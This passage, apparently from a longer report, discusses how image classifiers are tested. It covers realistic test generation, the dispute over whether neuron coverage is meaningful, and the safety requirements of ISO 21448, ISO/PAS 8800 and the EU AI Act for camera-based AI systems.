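Some researchers think testers should focus on images that could plausibly occur. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, object both to static that a network confidently labels "cheetah" and to the altered photographs that some testing programs produce. They argue that such images are unlikely to appear in practice and that it isn't clear what a developer should do when a network fails on them.

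Their alternative uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress each training image into a short list of numbers and turn the list back into an image. For MNIST, the list has 400 numbers. The program changes these numbers instead of the pixels as it searches, so its results usually look like digits. When the team searched for images that produced a chosen level of unusual activity in a classifier, the new search produced something like a handwritten digit, while the pixel search produced static.

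*Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, by the same researchers, extended this work. More than 500 people judged 800 images made to confuse a classifier. They found the new method's images more confusing than those from other methods, which suggests that the images really were between two classes.

The team also showed that the method's realistic images can reveal faults in training data that an ordinary test tends to miss. They trained networks after mixing up some of the labels of two classes, such as 0 and 1. They then counted how often the search could turn an image of one class into an image that the network assigned to the other. On MNIST, when no more than 10% of the labels were mixed up, this count had a correlation of 0.88 with the amount of mixing, compared with 0.53 for errors on ordinary test pictures.

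But a generator learns what is realistic from a particular collection of images. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that if the collection contains few faces from one ethnic group, the generator will rarely produce them. It is also unlikely to produce a black frame if the collection contains none, even though cameras do sometimes go black. The generator can also lose information. A classifier labelled 67.4% of a set of small ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 59.5% after the best generator had compressed and rebuilt them.

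Whether an image is too unrealistic to matter depends on where the system gets its images. A road camera will probably never record evolved static that a network classifies as a lion, but mud can cover the lens and sunlight can overexpose the picture. But if a search engine accepts uploads, someone can add a meaningless image made to match many captions. Unrealistic images also help explain how a network decides, even if it will never receive them in use. Kang and colleagues' objection applies most strongly to treating failures on such images as an estimate of how often a system will fail.

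### Does activating more neurons make a better test?

With so many possible images, testers need some way to decide whether they have tried enough. Software engineers often measure how much of a program's code their tests run, since code that no test has run may contain an undiscovered bug. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed a similar measure for neural networks, called neuron coverage. It is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test image activates above a threshold $t$:

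$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\bigl|\{\,n \in N : \max_{x \in T} \text{out}(n, x) > t\,\}\bigr|}{|N|}$$

Here $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ is the set of test images and $\text{out}(n, x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ for image $x$. If one image activates three of a network's ten neurons and a second image activates two others, coverage is 50%. Ordinary code coverage is of little use for a neural network, because in most of the systems Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input ran all the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons.

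DeepXplore, a testing program, takes an ordinary image and several networks trained for the same task. It uses the gradient to change the image so that one network disagrees with the others and inactive neurons become active. If the networks disagree, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the new image. The program found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One driving network correctly steered left on a photograph of a road but steered right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

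These results show that the program finds faults, but not that higher coverage helps it find them. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults found with such methods more likely come from the adversarial search.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested whether attacks succeed more often when neuron coverage is higher. They took two standard attacks that make small changes to images and added a term that rewards more even activation across the neurons. By varying the settings, they produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks. Only two of the 64 correlations between coverage and attack success were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

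The added term competes with the attack's original goal, so it is not surprising that some attacks became less successful. The experiment also counts only adversarial examples as faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the goal of a search for test images, though they don't claim that coverage is useless.

High coverage can also be too easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all the neurons. The measure can't distinguish a thorough test from a poor one if both score close to 100%. Activating a neuron with static also counts the same as activating it with a photograph of a pedestrian. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment that retrained networks on images from a coverage-driven search. Higher coverage did not bring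 a matching improvement in the networks' quality.

Later measures also have problems. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, cites evidence that earlier measures do not easily combine good error detection with sensitivity to the variety of the test images. A newer measure, NLC, scores how widely activations vary. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), Kim, Humbatova and colleagues point out that adding images can lower this score. If two images give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more images with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set tests everything the smaller one did.

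One research team recommends measuring whether a test set exposes faults of many kinds. No comprehensive collection of real faults exists yet, but researchers can create artificial ones that imitate common programming and training mistakes. The team made 101 faulty versions of CIFAR-10 networks. The ordinary test set exposed 44 of them, and a set of images with small changes that did not alter the network's answers exposed 46. Each set missed more than half, though some of the faults may have had little effect on the network's behaviour.

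Testers could evaluate probe images in the same way, by training networks to rely on backgrounds, colours or marks in a corner and then checking which of these faults the probes reveal. This would measure how well the probes detect known faults, but not how often a network would fail in use.

### What standards and law require

The older safety standard for electronics in cars, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken chip or a software bug. But a classifier can mistake static for an object even when its hardware and software work as designed. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes ISO 21448, published in June 2022, as a response to this gap. The newer standard covers hazards caused by a system's inadequate specification or performance, including the limitations of AI algorithms, and applies to systems from basic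 driver assistance to full automation.

ISO 21448 uses the term "triggering condition" for a circumstance that turns such a weakness into hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, one condition can make a highway assistant steer wrongly, and another can make the driver-monitoring camera fail. Harm occurs only if both conditions arise while the driver is inattentive. A test of the steering network alone can't show how often this combination will happen.

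The standard's examples of testing include simulation, test tracks, long-term vehicle tests and deliberately introducing possible triggering conditions. A blank or noisy camera frame could be one such condition. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes a cycle in which engineers look for critical triggering conditions, improve the design and test it again in realistic scenarios.

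Passing a fixed set of images is not enough to meet the standard's aim of avoiding unreasonable risk. Developers have to set a criterion for acceptable risk, such as a maximum number of accidents per kilometre derived from traffic statistics, and assess unknown hazardous scenarios as well as known ones. Probe images mainly help with the known scenarios, because somebody has to think of a problem before making an image to test for it.

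ISO 21448 applies to a camera covered in ice, but not to an image that an attacker designed to fool the network, even if both reveal the same weakness. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which a separate standard covers.

In December 2024, ISO added more specific guidance on AI in road vehicles with ISO/PAS 8800. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before a full standard is ready. It covers training and test data, evidence that an AI component is safe, and monitoring after release.

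Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, including many that identify people remotely by their faces, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, developers must also protect them against manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article doesn't require particular test images or set a pass mark, and it doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own EU approval rules.

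These duties have not taken effect yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### What else a safety argument needs

Developers need evidence of how a system performs on the kinds of images it will receive. For a security camera, this means testing on a random sample of frames from the buildings, seasons and lighting conditions in which it will operate. If covered lenses are a concern, the developer can cover real cameras and record what they produce instead of relying only on perfectly black images. The random sample can be used to estimate the overall failure rate, and testing on the recordings shows how the system handles a rare condition that the sample may not contain.

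Monitoring has to continue after release because cameras age and surroundings change. ISO 21448 has a separate part on this phase, but the 2019 version did not. Reviewing alarms can reveal false positives but not missed objects, so people also need to check a random sample of images that raised no alarm.

The system also needs a fallback, a safe way to respond when its camera or network can't be trusted. In ISO's example of a sensor blocked by ice, the driver has to respond. Something has to detect the problem before the fallback can begin. A simple program can recognise a uniform frame without a neural network by checking whether the pixel values vary, but this check will miss a sharp, normal-looking photograph of the wrong scene.

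Developers should test the fallback as part of the complete system. For example, they can feed black frames into a driver-assistance system and measure whether it warns the driver and whether the driver takes over in time. A fallback that activates too often also causes problems, such as a car that keeps braking for no reason. Human review can fail too, as the students in the Baltimore County case allege it did.

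For some narrow claims, a mathematical proof can replace sampling. Kang and colleagues mention methods for proving that a network gives the same label to every image within a certain distance of a chosen picture. Such a proof covers even the worst case within that distance, which random tests can't do. A developer could try to prove that a classifier has low confidence on every image close to a black frame, including those with faint sensor noise. The calculation may be impractical for a large network, and the proof would not cover a white frame or an unfamiliar animal.
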